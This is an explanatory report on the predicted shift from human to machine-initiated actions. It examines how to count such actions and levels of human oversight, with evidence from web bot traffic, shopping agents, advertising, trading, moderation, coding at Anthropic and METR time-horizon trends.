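# When machines take most actions: the shift from human to machine-initiated actions and control over resource allocation

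## What is the predicted shift from human to machine actions, and how would it be counted?

Machines are predicted to take over from people most of the small steps involved in getting things done, such as looking up prices, sending messages, placing orders and moving files. People have long handed some of these steps to machines. A thermostat turns on the boiler, and a bank's computer pays the rent on the first of the month. A newer kind of machine is the AI agent, an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending a message or making a payment. A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, and the agent plans some steps, takes one, checks the result and goes on to the next.

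Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects a "general switchover" of "agentic actions" from predominantly human to predominantly machine. He made the prediction in a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, the second in an annual series on human-centred AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *2026 Cosmos HAI Lab Lecture with Jack Clark, Co-founder of Anthropic*. It takes up four sentences in the middle of a list of forecasts about the economy and science in the lecture text, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 458*.

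Clark makes three claims in those four sentences. The first is that machines will act more often than people do. The second concerns resource allocation, which means deciding who gets money, labour, goods, energy, land or computing power, and for what use. Clark expects "chunks" of it to shift to machines as they take more of the actions. Third, he thinks the environment people live in will depend more and more on "machines that we only lightly control."

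Any of these claims could be true without the others. Machines could send billions of requests a day without controlling a budget, and a single program could run a very large fund while people still took nearly all actions. Either could happen under close or light supervision. Clark gives no argument connecting the claims. He links them only with the word "follow", which could mean "come later" or "come as a result". Later in the same list, he treats the division of scarce computing power as something societies will get to choose, perhaps by giving science preferential access to some of it. That fits poorly with the idea that allocation simply follows activity.

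He also gives no date, unit of action or starting level for the shift, so nobody could say afterwards whether he had been right. He says only that it will happen "quickly", though he names months for other predictions in the lecture. He gives April 2027 for a discovery by people and an AI system that will later win a Nobel Prize, and December 2028 for AI systems that design their own successors. It is also unclear whether he is counting actions or machines. His first sentence is about actions, but in the next he says that machines taking autonomous actions will "outnumber humans", which is a count of machines.

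Anthropic sells agents, and it benefits when customers believe that agents will soon be everywhere. *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes two of its products, Claude Code for programming and Claude Cowork for general office work. But Clark also told the same audience that slowing AI development would probably be a good thing if the world could coordinate it, which does not serve that commercial interest. He describes returning from parental leave to find that colleagues had stopped writing code and now managed Claude's work instead. This is firsthand evidence, but it comes from a software company whose staff are enthusiastic about AI, and it may or may not apply elsewhere.

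### What counts as a machine's action?

There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and shows that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI emphasizes independence in finishing a task, while Anthropic emphasizes a model's control over its own process. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which Clark co-wrote, defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions. It uses this definition because each tool use leaves a record that can be counted.

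An action is a step that changes something outside the system or requests something from outside it. Suppose an agent files expenses after a business trip. Working out that a blurry photograph shows a hotel bill is internal, so it doesn't count. Fetching the expense policy from the company's shared drive is a request, so it counts, and so does submitting the claim. One person might log this job as a single action (a claim filed) and another as forty (every click and look-up). Both are reasonable, so readers can't interpret a count without knowing its unit.

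It is harder to decide whether to attribute an action to a person or a machine. An action is machine-initiated if a program's output determined its timing and content and no person requested that particular action. It is machine-executed if a machine carries it out after a person has chosen it.

A standing order at a bank is easy to classify. The customer sets the payee, the amount and the date, but each monthly payment counts as machine-executed because the bank's computer carries it out.

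A thermostat is harder to classify. The householder chose 20 degrees, but nobody chose 6:42 in the morning as the moment for the boiler to start. The device and the room temperature determine the timing but not the content, since the thermostat has only one possible response and a person chose it in advance. Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" agents built from rules that pair a condition with a response, and note that a purely reactive system can act only in situations that its designer fully considered beforehand. It seems right to call the thermostat machine-executed, because the householder picked both the rule and the response. If each click of the relay counted as machine-initiated instead, machines probably overtook people decades ago, before Clark predicted that they would.

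With a trading program the balance tips. A firm writes the strategy and sets limits on losses, and the program then picks the security, the price, the quantity and the millisecond. No one at the firm asked for that order. It is machine-initiated, although the program may contain nothing that anyone would call AI. (A simple instruction to sell if the price drops below $40 is much nearer to the thermostat.)

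Suppose an office manager tells an agent to "keep the office stocked". The agent notices that the printer paper is low, compares suppliers and orders six boxes on a Tuesday. The order is machine-initiated because the manager chose only the goal, and the agent decided what to buy and when. If the manager had typed "order six boxes of the usual paper today", the same purchase would have been only machine-executed.

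One could object that the manager started the whole chain of actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, and by that definition the order for paper traces back to a person. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) goes further and argues that current agents have no independent goals, so what the user specifies determines what they do. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, hold nearly the opposite view. They point out that an agent asked to plan a poetry reading must settle the venue, the guest list and any schedule clashes, none of which the user has thought about. They conclude that the agent has made decisions, and even that it has goals of its own. A count doesn't need to resolve this dispute over goals. If a human request at the start of the chain made every later action human,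 the switchover could never happen, whatever machines did. If the count instead depends on whether a person requested *that particular action*, the prediction can at least turn out to be true or false.

The same distinction separates two kinds of control. A person has direct control over an allocation when they decide it themselves or approve it before it takes effect. They have indirect control when they set the goals, budgets, rules or ownership and others, human or machine, decide the particulars. The office manager who signs off each order has direct control. If the manager instead gives the agent $300 a month and a list of approved suppliers, that control becomes indirect. Heads of department have always run their staff in much the same way.

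People also seem to distinguish between these things. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) made separate judgments about how much work an AI should carry out, how much it should lead, how closely they wanted to stay involved, and who should keep authority over consequential decisions.

Inside AI companies, machines already carry out far more of the work than they decide on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed about their own research. As of November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. That figure combines lines that an engineer asked for in detail with lines that the agent added because its own plan called for them. Anthropic also reports a measure closer to initiation, the share of research work that Claude "leads", meaning that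 it completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct and approve. In August 2026 that share was 26%. People still set the higher-level directions and made the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Within a few months, Anthropic could therefore report a machine share of more than 90%, 26% or near zero, depending on whether it counted code written, research work led or consequential decisions made.

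### Three forms of oversight

Supervision comes in forms that differ mainly in when the person gets a say.

When an action needs prior approval, the agent waits until someone agrees. Claude Code works this way by default. A user can also approve a whole plan at once. In Anthropic's Plan Mode, the agent lists its intended steps, and the user edits and accepts them all before it begins. The user has then approved the steps in the plan, but not the lookups and retries that the agent adds along the way.

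Monitoring with power to intervene lets the action go ahead while a person watches and can stop it or take over. Review afterwards lets a person reverse a payment or tighten a rule, but not prevent what has already happened. That limit matters more when the action can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by a model), Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. The typical case was an email to a customer.

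By the definitions above, only prior approval is direct control. Under light supervision, most actions take effect without a person having examined them, which is a fair reading of what Clark meant by machines we only lightly control. Engineers have graded automation for decades, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machinery. The five-level scale by Feng and colleagues names each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An agent can reach light supervision earlier on this scale than the labels suggest. At the approver level, it asks for approval only in risk situations specified beforehand, so in ordinary operation most of its actions take effect without the user seeing them.

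Requiring approval before each action is not necessarily stricter than other forms of oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the requests for permission. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that a person who delegates a great deal and takes control back in time may oversee a system better than one who delegates little and inspects nothing. Anthropic similarly argues that what matters is being able to step in at the right moment. Anthropic has an interest in this view, since its product is more pleasant to use with fewer interruptions, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

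### The action share

The obvious measure of Clark's first claim is the fraction of actions that machines initiate. Call it the action share. Take every action in some stated domain over some stated period, whether by people or by machines, and number them *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let mᵢ be 1 if a machine initiated action *i* and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be the weight the action gets. Then

**action share = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ**

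or, in words, the weighted sum of machine-initiated actions divided by the weighted sum of all actions. The formula is simple and the weights are where people will disagree. Give every event a weight of one, and the result tells you about traffic. Count each decision once and ignore the steps that led to it, and it tells you who settles things. One can also weight an action by the money it moves, or by the harm it would do if it were wrong.

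The machine share of actions depends heavily on what counts as an action. Suppose two people want headphones. One sends an agent, which reads 1,000 web pages and recommends a pair, and the person approves the purchase. The other reads 5 pages and buys a pair. The agent made 1,000 of the 1,005 page requests, so the machine share of page requests is 99.5%. People made both final purchase decisions, so the machine share of those decisions is zero.

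The other weights in this example use invented numbers. The agent's user spends $80 and the other shopper $20. A badly chosen page wastes one cent, while a bad purchase costs a quarter of its price in postage and bother. The right-hand column below repeats the calculations for the case where the user lets the agent buy without asking.

| Weight | User approves the purchase | Agent buys without asking |
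|---|---|---|
| One per event (page requests) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| One per purchase decision | 0% | 50% |
| Money spent | 0% | 80% |
| Harm if wrong (pages and purchases) | about 29% | about 86% |

The page count in the top row is the same in both columns, even though a person gave up control over the spending of $80 between them. Someone who watched only web requests would have missed that change. The figures in the other rows jump, each by a different amount.

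Every weight has problems. Counting decisions requires defining a decision. The agent that read 1,000 pages showed its user only one pair of headphones, which gave it agenda control, the influence over a decision that comes from choosing which options the decider sees. The purchase row scores this as zero, even if the user tapped "approve" without looking. *Who Delegates to AI?* instead counts the agents that practitioners have configured to do particular tasks, on the grounds that setting one up is a commitment to delegate. By that measure, an agent told to "keep the office stocked" counts once, no matter how much paper it buys.

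Harm is the weight that most people would probably care about, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic had Claude score individual tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Routine checks on whether a computer system was still running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. If riskier actions were generally less autonomous, a plain count would overstate the share of consequential activity that machines initiate. But Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and a 4.4 isn't necessarily four times as bad as a 1.1, so the scores can't simply be used as weights in the formula.

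Machines can also easily inflate the plain count. Anthropic notes that its sample over-represents jobs with long chains of tool calls, such as programming, which involves repeated file edits. Pistillo and colleagues expect any ratio of human to AI work inside the laboratories to be inflated from now on. Their example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the mathematics of fluids, for which the company ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours. The agents produced 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would take one person about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Counting by tokens would make the human contribution to that project look negligible, even though it included the decision to undertake it.

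To calculate the share of actions that machines take, human and machine actions must be logged in the same place and in the same unit, which happens in few domains besides web traffic. Anthropic's million tool calls all came from AI systems, so they can be used to measure how independently agents act but not what fraction of all actions they take.

### Why counting agents is worse

Counting agents instead of actions, as Clark's remark that machines will outnumber humans suggests, is difficult because it is unclear what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues, who are interested in legal liability, illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when an app offers to speed up his internet connection, and Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a service that runs on another company's model, a cluster of small open-source agents probes the router,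 and the Alexa in the house coordinates with all of them. The Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies with a single purpose, or eighteen, since each has its own task and memory. The small agents might be separate actors or just parts of the others.

More careful observation wouldn't fully settle what counts as one agent. An agent's model, instructions and memory can be replaced piece by piece until nothing of the original remains, and nothing in the logs determines when it became a different agent. Copies can exist for a few minutes and disappear, and two copies can behave alike while pursuing different ends. In practice, Anthropic also has no reliable way to tell which requests to its public service belong to the same agent session, which is why its study counted tool calls. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as reporting that about 30,000 agents were doing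 research and engineering work there at any one time in August 2026. That number depends on whether a sub-agent, a helper that another agent starts for part of a job, counts as a separate agent.

In the headphones example, with one agent and two people, machines are a third of the parties involved. If the agent splits the reading among fifty copies, twenty pages each, and each copy is counted, machines become 50 out of 52 parties, or 96%. Nothing has changed for the shops or for either buyer. The machine share of page requests is still 99.5%, because machines still make 1,000 requests and a person makes 5.

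Action counts aren't perfectly steady either, because two copies may fetch the same page, and copies send one another messages, which Anthropic's definition of an agent treats as actions. Counting only actions that reach outside the group of copies, such as requesting a page or placing an order, excludes the messages. The duplicate page request should still count, since the website had to serve the page twice.

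## Where do machines already act more often than people?

Machines already make more than half of all requests for web pages. They also place nearly all the bids in online advertising auctions, send most of the orders on the large electronic stock exchanges and, at Anthropic, write most of the code. People have handed over much more control in some of these domains than in others. An advertising program determines which advert a person sees and what the advertiser pays, while most programs that fetch web pages only copy them. Agents that shop on someone's behalf come closest to what Clark describes, but so far they account for very little traffic.

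### Have bots passed people on the web?

The best-known count comes from Cloudflare, a company whose network sits between websites and their visitors. More than 20% of the web is behind that network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that bots (programs that visit websites automatically) had passed "human traffic online for the first time" (The Indian Express, 2026). The company's figures attributed 57.5% of traffic to bots and 42.5% to people.

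Prince had first expected this at the end of 2027, then early in 2027. In March 2026 he was still telling a conference audience that it wouldn't happen before 2027, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on online marketing. He attributed the earlier date to fast-growing "agentic traffic", but admitted that the data were "a bit messy" and that he couldn't say exactly when bots had overtaken people. The bots' share varies considerably from day to day. TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026) put it at about 56%, with a high of 62% in the preceding week.

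The unit here is the HTTP request, the message a browser or program sends to ask a website for something. Opening one page takes many requests, first for the HTML file, which holds the text and layout, and then for each picture, font and script. Prince's 57.5% covers only the requests for HTML. Radar, Cloudflare's public dashboard, had let users compare bots and people on HTML requests alone for just two weeks, since Cloudflare (2026) added a content-type filter on 20 May.

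When every type of content is counted, people still make many more requests than bots. For *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), TechnologyChecker downloaded Radar's figures and found that bots made 34.8% of all requests in June and a provisional 35.5% in the third quarter. TechnologyChecker sells data about websites, but its figure of 31.96% for April 2026 agrees with the 32% that Cloudflare's Wildani and Ahmad reported across the network that month in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*.

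Both June figures can be right if a page opened by a person leads to about two and a half times as many requests in total as a page fetched by a bot. This is plausible because a browser has to load pictures and scripts to display the page, while a program that collects only text can skip them. Phone apps also widen the gap between the two figures, since people can scroll through a feed for hours without requesting much HTML.

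*Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, a hostile blog post on flyingpenguin, accuses Prince of passing off the HTML number as a fact about the whole internet. The post is right that "human traffic online" covers much more than page requests, and the same dashboard showed that this broader traffic was about two-thirds human. It also points out that Cloudflare sells a service for charging crawlers, which gives the company a reason to talk up the number of bots. None of this shows that Prince meant to deceive anyone, and there is a good case for counting pages. Someone who opens a news article makes one choice, but the browser may then send forty requests for photographs and fonts. Nobody chose those requests, and by the definitions used earlier they are machine-executed.

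Page counts also miss some machine activity. Programs often request data directly from a website's database instead of loading a page, and such requests make up more than half of the dynamic traffic that Cloudflare handles, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). Cloudflare also lets site owners give AI agents a stripped-down text version of a page. Radar counts that format separately, so the HTML count leaves out agents' requests for it.

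The words "for the first time" are harder to defend than the choice of unit, because bots already made most HTML requests at the start of 2025. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) divides the year's requests among people, AI bots, Googlebot (Google's crawler, which gathers pages both for search and for training AI) and all other bots. At the start of the year, the other bots alone made half of the requests, seven percentage points more than people did. People therefore made about 43% and bots of all kinds about 57%, almost exactly the split that Prince announced 17 months later. In early June 2025 the gap between the other bots and people reached 25 points, so people can't have made more than 37.5% of the requests. By 2 December people's share had recovered to 47%, which was more than the other bots' 44% but still less than half of all requests.

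Cloudflare may have sorted its traffic differently in the two years, in which case the two years' figures can't be compared and "first" is still unsupported. If the sorting was the same, the event Prince was forecasting in March 2026 had already happened at least once, so the missed forecast is very weak evidence of how fast agents are spreading. Rynne Whitnah, an engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?*, similarly said that scrapers and search indexers had long outnumbered people online, and called the new figure "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one".

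Mixing up the denominators makes the change look much larger than it was. FlowingData (2026) compared Prince's announcement with a bot share of 30% nine months earlier and asked whether the share would reach 90% next year. In an earlier Cloudflare post, that 30% was a share of all requests. By that measure, bots rose from 30.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 33.2% in the second quarter of 2026. PPC Land reported that training crawlers made up 50.6% of "the total" and search crawlers 10.7%. Those add up to 61.3%, more than the 57.4% it gave for all bots, so they must be shares of something smaller, probably AI crawling.

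The rise looks real. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, the bot share of all requests grew by 5.4 points. Some of that may come from relabelling. On 24 September the share jumped by about two points in a day, with jumps in the United States, Germany and Singapore at the same time, and TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated. But HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, found growth of a similar size. Its *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that automated traffic at its customers grew by 23.5% in 2025, while human traffic grew by 3.1%. At those rates, a machine share of 50% would rise by about 4.5 points in a year.

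HUMAN's chief executive put the machine share at about 50% in MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026). Security firms tend to report higher shares than Cloudflare's overall figure because they protect login pages and checkouts, where bot traffic is concentrated.

All of these counts depend on telling bots from people, and a disguised bot is counted as a person if nobody detects it. PPC Land describes a dispute in which Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to the declared crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, and another 3 to 6 million to a crawler disguised as an ordinary browser. Counts by location can also mislead. In one week of June 2026, bots made 76.6% of the requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico, a difference that mostly reflects where companies rent servers.

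The table puts the main web figures next to the two that Anthropic reports about its own work.

| What is counted | Machine share | When | Who measured it | Do machines initiate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for web pages (HTML) | about 57% | January 2025 | Belson, for Cloudflare | Mostly |
| Requests for web pages (HTML) | 53% | 2 December 2025 | Belson, for Cloudflare | Mostly |
| Requests for web pages (HTML) | 57.5% | Early June 2026 | Cloudflare | Mostly |
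| All web requests | 35.5%, provisional | July to September 2026 | Cloudflare, compiled by TechnologyChecker | Some are only executed |
| Traffic at customers of a security firm | about 50% | 2026 (interview) | HUMAN Security's chief executive, in MediaPost | Some are only executed |
| Code merged at Anthropic | more than 90% | 2026 | Anthropic | Partly |
| Research work that Claude "leads" | 26% | August 2026 | Anthropic | Yes, within goals that people set |

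The web counts combine machine-initiated requests with requests that are only machine-executed. A crawler follows links and decides what to fetch next and when, so its requests are machine-initiated, even though nobody would have called a search crawler an agent in 2005. Other bots only carry out their owners' instructions. For example, a monitoring program that checks every minute whether a shop's website is up does exactly what its owner told it to do, so its requests are only machine-executed.

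### Crawlers and agents

Cloudflare's own breakdown of AI bots doesn't support Prince's view that agents caused the crossing, or Weiss and colleagues' similar attribution of it to "agent traffic". Its dashboard sorts AI bots by purpose. Some collect text for training models, some build search indexes, and some visit a page because a user has just asked a chatbot for something. Cloudflare calls the last group "user action", and it is the nearest category in the data to an agent working for a person. By TechnologyChecker's reading, user action made up 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 47.6% for training. Much of the rest was mixed-purpose crawling like Googlebot's.

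User-action traffic grew by a factor of more than 21 between January and early December 2025 in Belson's data, but it started from almost nothing. All AI bots other than Googlebot averaged only 4.2% of HTML requests over that year. The bot share rose by four or five points between December 2025 and June 2026. Agents could have supplied some of that increase, but they can't account for the 53% share that bots already had in December.

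HUMAN Security's figures support the same conclusion, with a complication. The company calls a system "agentic" only if it moves around a site, fills in forms and carries out transactions. This traffic grew by 7,851% in 2025, a figure much of the press repeated. By December it had reached 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, while training crawlers made up 74% and "scrapers" 24%.

HUMAN, however, uses "scraper" for programs that fetch fresh information for an AI product, including when a user asks a chatbot a question. ChatGPT-User, which does this for people using ChatGPT, produced 31.8% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN saw in 2025, while scrapers as a whole produced 31.9%. HUMAN evidently counts most or all of ChatGPT-User's visits as scraping, although a person's question prompted each one. So the share of AI traffic that comes from machines acting on someone's behalf is either below 2% or close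 to a third, depending on whether looking something up is enough to make a program an agent. It is enough under the definition in the previous section, because requesting a page counts as an action and the program chose the page.

In September 2026, Anthropic's program that fetches pages for people using Claude was the third-busiest bot among those whose identity Cloudflare had verified, making 5.7% of their requests. It had suddenly entered the rankings in June, and TechnologyChecker thinks this was because Cloudflare had begun to recognise it. If so, Cloudflare may have counted many visits initiated by people in another category before then.

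MediaPost reported HUMAN's chief executive as saying that about 2% of all the online traffic his company observed was agentic. This much-quoted figure cannot be right if agents were 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, because AI-driven traffic would then be larger than all traffic. The 2% is probably the 1.7% rounded up and applied to all traffic instead of AI-driven traffic. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who wrote a report on agent traffic in July, told Fortune (2026) that "a lot of missing pieces of information" remained, even though the data mostly pointed to more bots.

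Many of these requests fail, but they still count toward the machine share of requests. In the third quarter of 2026, websites answered 37% of crawler requests with an error, up from 14% a year before, and delivered the content for only 47%. Some errors mean the page doesn't exist, and Wildani and Ahmad note that crawlers often follow bad links. But site owners have also started to turn crawlers away or ask for payment. Cloudflare's customers now send more than a billion "payment required" replies a day, according to PPC Land.

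On the web, then, machines have taken over many events but few decisions. A crawler's choice of which page to copy next matters to the owner who pays for the server but has little effect on anyone else. An agent that reads twenty shops' pages for one customer gains agenda control, but we can't tell from page counts how often the customer takes its advice.

### Purchases by agents

HUMAN Security presents 2025 as the year agents began paying for things as well as reading pages. It found that 77% of agentic traffic was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. The company treats the checkout visits as evidence that agents now complete transactions "without direct human involvement".

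A visit to a checkout page is weak evidence that an agent completed a purchase. The agent may have stopped there for its user to confirm the order, or the shop may have rejected it. Programs also load such pages for reasons other than buying. PPC Land reported that the web-hosting company Kinsta found a single crawler that requested the shopping-cart pages of WordPress sites 3.75 million times in one day. HUMAN tries to keep crawlers out of its agentic category, but it warns that a legitimate shopping assistant and a fraudster's program can behave identically.

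Even if every one of those visits ended in a sale, sales would account for only about 0.04% of AI-driven traffic (2.3% of 1.7%), or roughly one request in 2,500. There was no surge in HUMAN's update for May 2026, when the checkout share was 2.4% and agentic traffic had fallen by 4.3% from the month before. Shops are hardly ready for agents either. Originality.ai, which makes software for detecting AI text, scanned more than three million websites for a study published the same month and found 26 that had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard meant to let agents buy from shops.

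None of this measures the share of purchases made by machines. That would require a count of completed orders that recorded whether a person had approved each one. The traffic suggests the share is very low. People use agents to look for things but, in the great majority of cases, still seem to make the purchase themselves.

### Advertising and financial markets

In online advertising, software was choosing which adverts people see long before AI agents were widely discussed. When someone opens a page with a space for an advert, the site's software offers that space for sale. Programs acting for different advertisers each estimate what this viewer is worth and send a bid, and the winner's advert appears as the page finishes loading. The auction takes a fraction of a second, which is too fast for a person to approve a bid.

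These bids are fully machine-initiated, since a program determines both when to bid and how much. They also allocate resources, though only a fraction of a cent at a time. The advertiser's staff still choose the campaign's budget, audience and goal, so they indirectly control total spending but have almost no control over where a given cent goes. Counting bids would exaggerate the change, because showing one advert can involve dozens of losing bids. Weighting the count by money would avoid this problem, since a program picks the recipient of nearly every payment in these auctions.

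Programs have also sent most of the orders on the big electronic stock exchanges for more than a decade. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, defines algorithmic trading much as this report defines initiation. A computer must determine details of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and for how many shares, with little or no human intervention. Software that only passes an order on to an exchange doesn't count.

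This definition still covers two different jobs. A trading firm's program may decide by itself to buy a share and sell it a second later. But when a pension fund wants a million shares in a company, its manager often gives the order to a program that splits it into thousands of small purchases over the day to avoid pushing up the price. The manager has chosen the company and the total, and the program chooses the time and size of each purchase. Both programs trade algorithmically, but only the first decides whether to own the shares.

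Fast programs account for a larger share of orders than of completed trades because they constantly place and cancel orders as prices move. Their share would be smaller still if investments were weighted by how long their owners kept them. Machines largely set short-term prices in these markets, while committees and individual savers still make many of the choices about how much to invest in shares.

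### Moderation and code

Social networks and online marketplaces remove far more posts and listings than their staff could read. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a platform to give its user a reason whenever it removes or restricts something, and all but the smallest platforms must send a copy of the reason to a public European Commission database. Each entry must state whether software found the material and whether the decision was fully automated, partly automated or made by a person.

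The two answers can give very different machine shares for the same set of removals. If software flags a video and a moderator watches it before taking it down, the machine found it but a person decided. The decision itself has moved to software only in the fully automated entries. This matters because somebody's post or livelihood can disappear without any person having looked at it. People write the rules beforehand, and the same law says that a platform can't leave an appeal to software alone, so a person reviews one of these removals only afterwards, and only if the user complains.

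The database is an imperfect count because platforms fill it in themselves, and an entry for a deleted spam comment counts the same as one for a suspended business account. It also records only what platforms restrict. Software makes a decision of a sort each time it examines a post and leaves it up, and these decisions must vastly outnumber the removals. The machine share of all moderation decisions is therefore probably higher than the machine share of recorded ones.

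In code, too, the machines' share of events has grown more than their share of decisions. Of the two Anthropic figures in the table, the 26% is the better guide to who is deciding, because counting lines of code, like counting page requests, overstates the machine's role. An agent can write 500 lines of routine tests in the time an engineer spends on a one-line fix to a billing error, and the fix may matter more. Claude now makes a good part of the decisions about *how* to do a piece of work at Anthropic. However, Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%, and the share is likely to be lower at employers with less enthusiastic staff.

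## How soon could machines take most actions elsewhere, and what slows them?

Outside the web, advertising and financial markets, people still seem to take most of the actions, and nobody has measured how fast that is changing. Forecasters rely instead on measured trends, such as growth in the length of tasks that agents can finish or in the number of chips available to run them. If machines started with 1% of the actions in some line of work, they would overtake people in under two years at the rate of the fastest of these trends, and in about nineteen years at the rate of the slowest.

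The pace depends on what agents can complete, what each action costs, how many agents the available chips can run, and how much people allow agents to do. Any one of these can hold machines back by itself, as when a cheap and capable agent isn't allowed to send payments.

### A simple model of the crossing

Suppose the ratio of machine actions to human actions doubles every T months. If machines start with a share s, the ratio starts at s/(1 − s), which for 1% is 1 to 99. Machines draw level when it reaches 1, so

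**months until machines reach half = T × log₂((1 − s) / s)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed. From a starting share of 1%, that is log₂(99), or about 6.6. If the ratio doubles every 4 months, the crossing takes about 27 months, and if it doubles every 12 months, 6.6 years. These figures illustrate this kind of growth and aren't forecasts. The starting share affects the wait less than the doubling time, T, does. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% adds only 13 months when T is 4 months, whereas tripling T triples the wait.

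Limits on computing power, suitable work or permissions can also keep machines from taking most actions, even when their actions have been doubling steadily. In an accounts department where people take 990 actions a day and agents take 10, agents would pass people at the seventh doubling, when they reach 1,280, if the human number stayed the same. But if the firm has bought enough computing power for only 500 agent actions a day, the machine share stops at 34%. If only 300 of the department's 1,000 daily steps are routine enough to hand over, agents replace people on those steps and their share stops at 30%. If the finance director lets agents prepare payments but not send them, the machine share of payments sent stays at zero. Early figures give little warning of these limits, because agents take 160 actions a day after four doublings whether or not there is a ceiling at 300 or 500.

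### How long a task can agents finish?

The usual measure of what agents can complete is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, most of them in software, and has an agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50%. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old set of tasks and every 89 days on its new one.

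The tests used to measure AI time horizons have nearly run out of tasks that are hard for the best models. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, less than three months after its predecessor reached about 5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

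Statisticians have found the trend in AI time horizons more certain than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, equal proportional gains in the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

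In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. Some of the new tasks are much longer, and some call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models asked to design new tests for AI produced none that METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding success, which works well when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and badly when nobody can quickly judge the work.

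Agents appear less capable in records of real work than in tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

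Some of that gap was to be expected. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to a problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Researchers may also hand over harder jobs as their agents improve, which would keep the success rate down. The 80% threshold is also demanding. At 50%, OpenAI's figures imply a length of about two hours.

Success falls surprisingly slowly as tasks get longer. Agents at OpenAI fail at more than a fifth of tasks that would take a person twenty minutes, yet they finish a third of tasks that would take most of a day. The kind of work must matter a good deal, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

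### What an action costs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that an hour's worth of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, against $50 to $100 for a software engineer. Those figures leave out the cost of checking the agent's work and redoing it when it fails. Suppose an attempt costs $5, an engineer paid $75 an hour spends 20 minutes checking it, and the agent fails half the time, leaving the engineer to do the job. The average cost is $5 for the attempt, $25 for checking and $37.50 for the engineer to redo failed jobs. The total is $67.50, only 10% less than doing without the agent. Raising the agent's success rate to 80% would save another $22.50, while making it free would save only $5.

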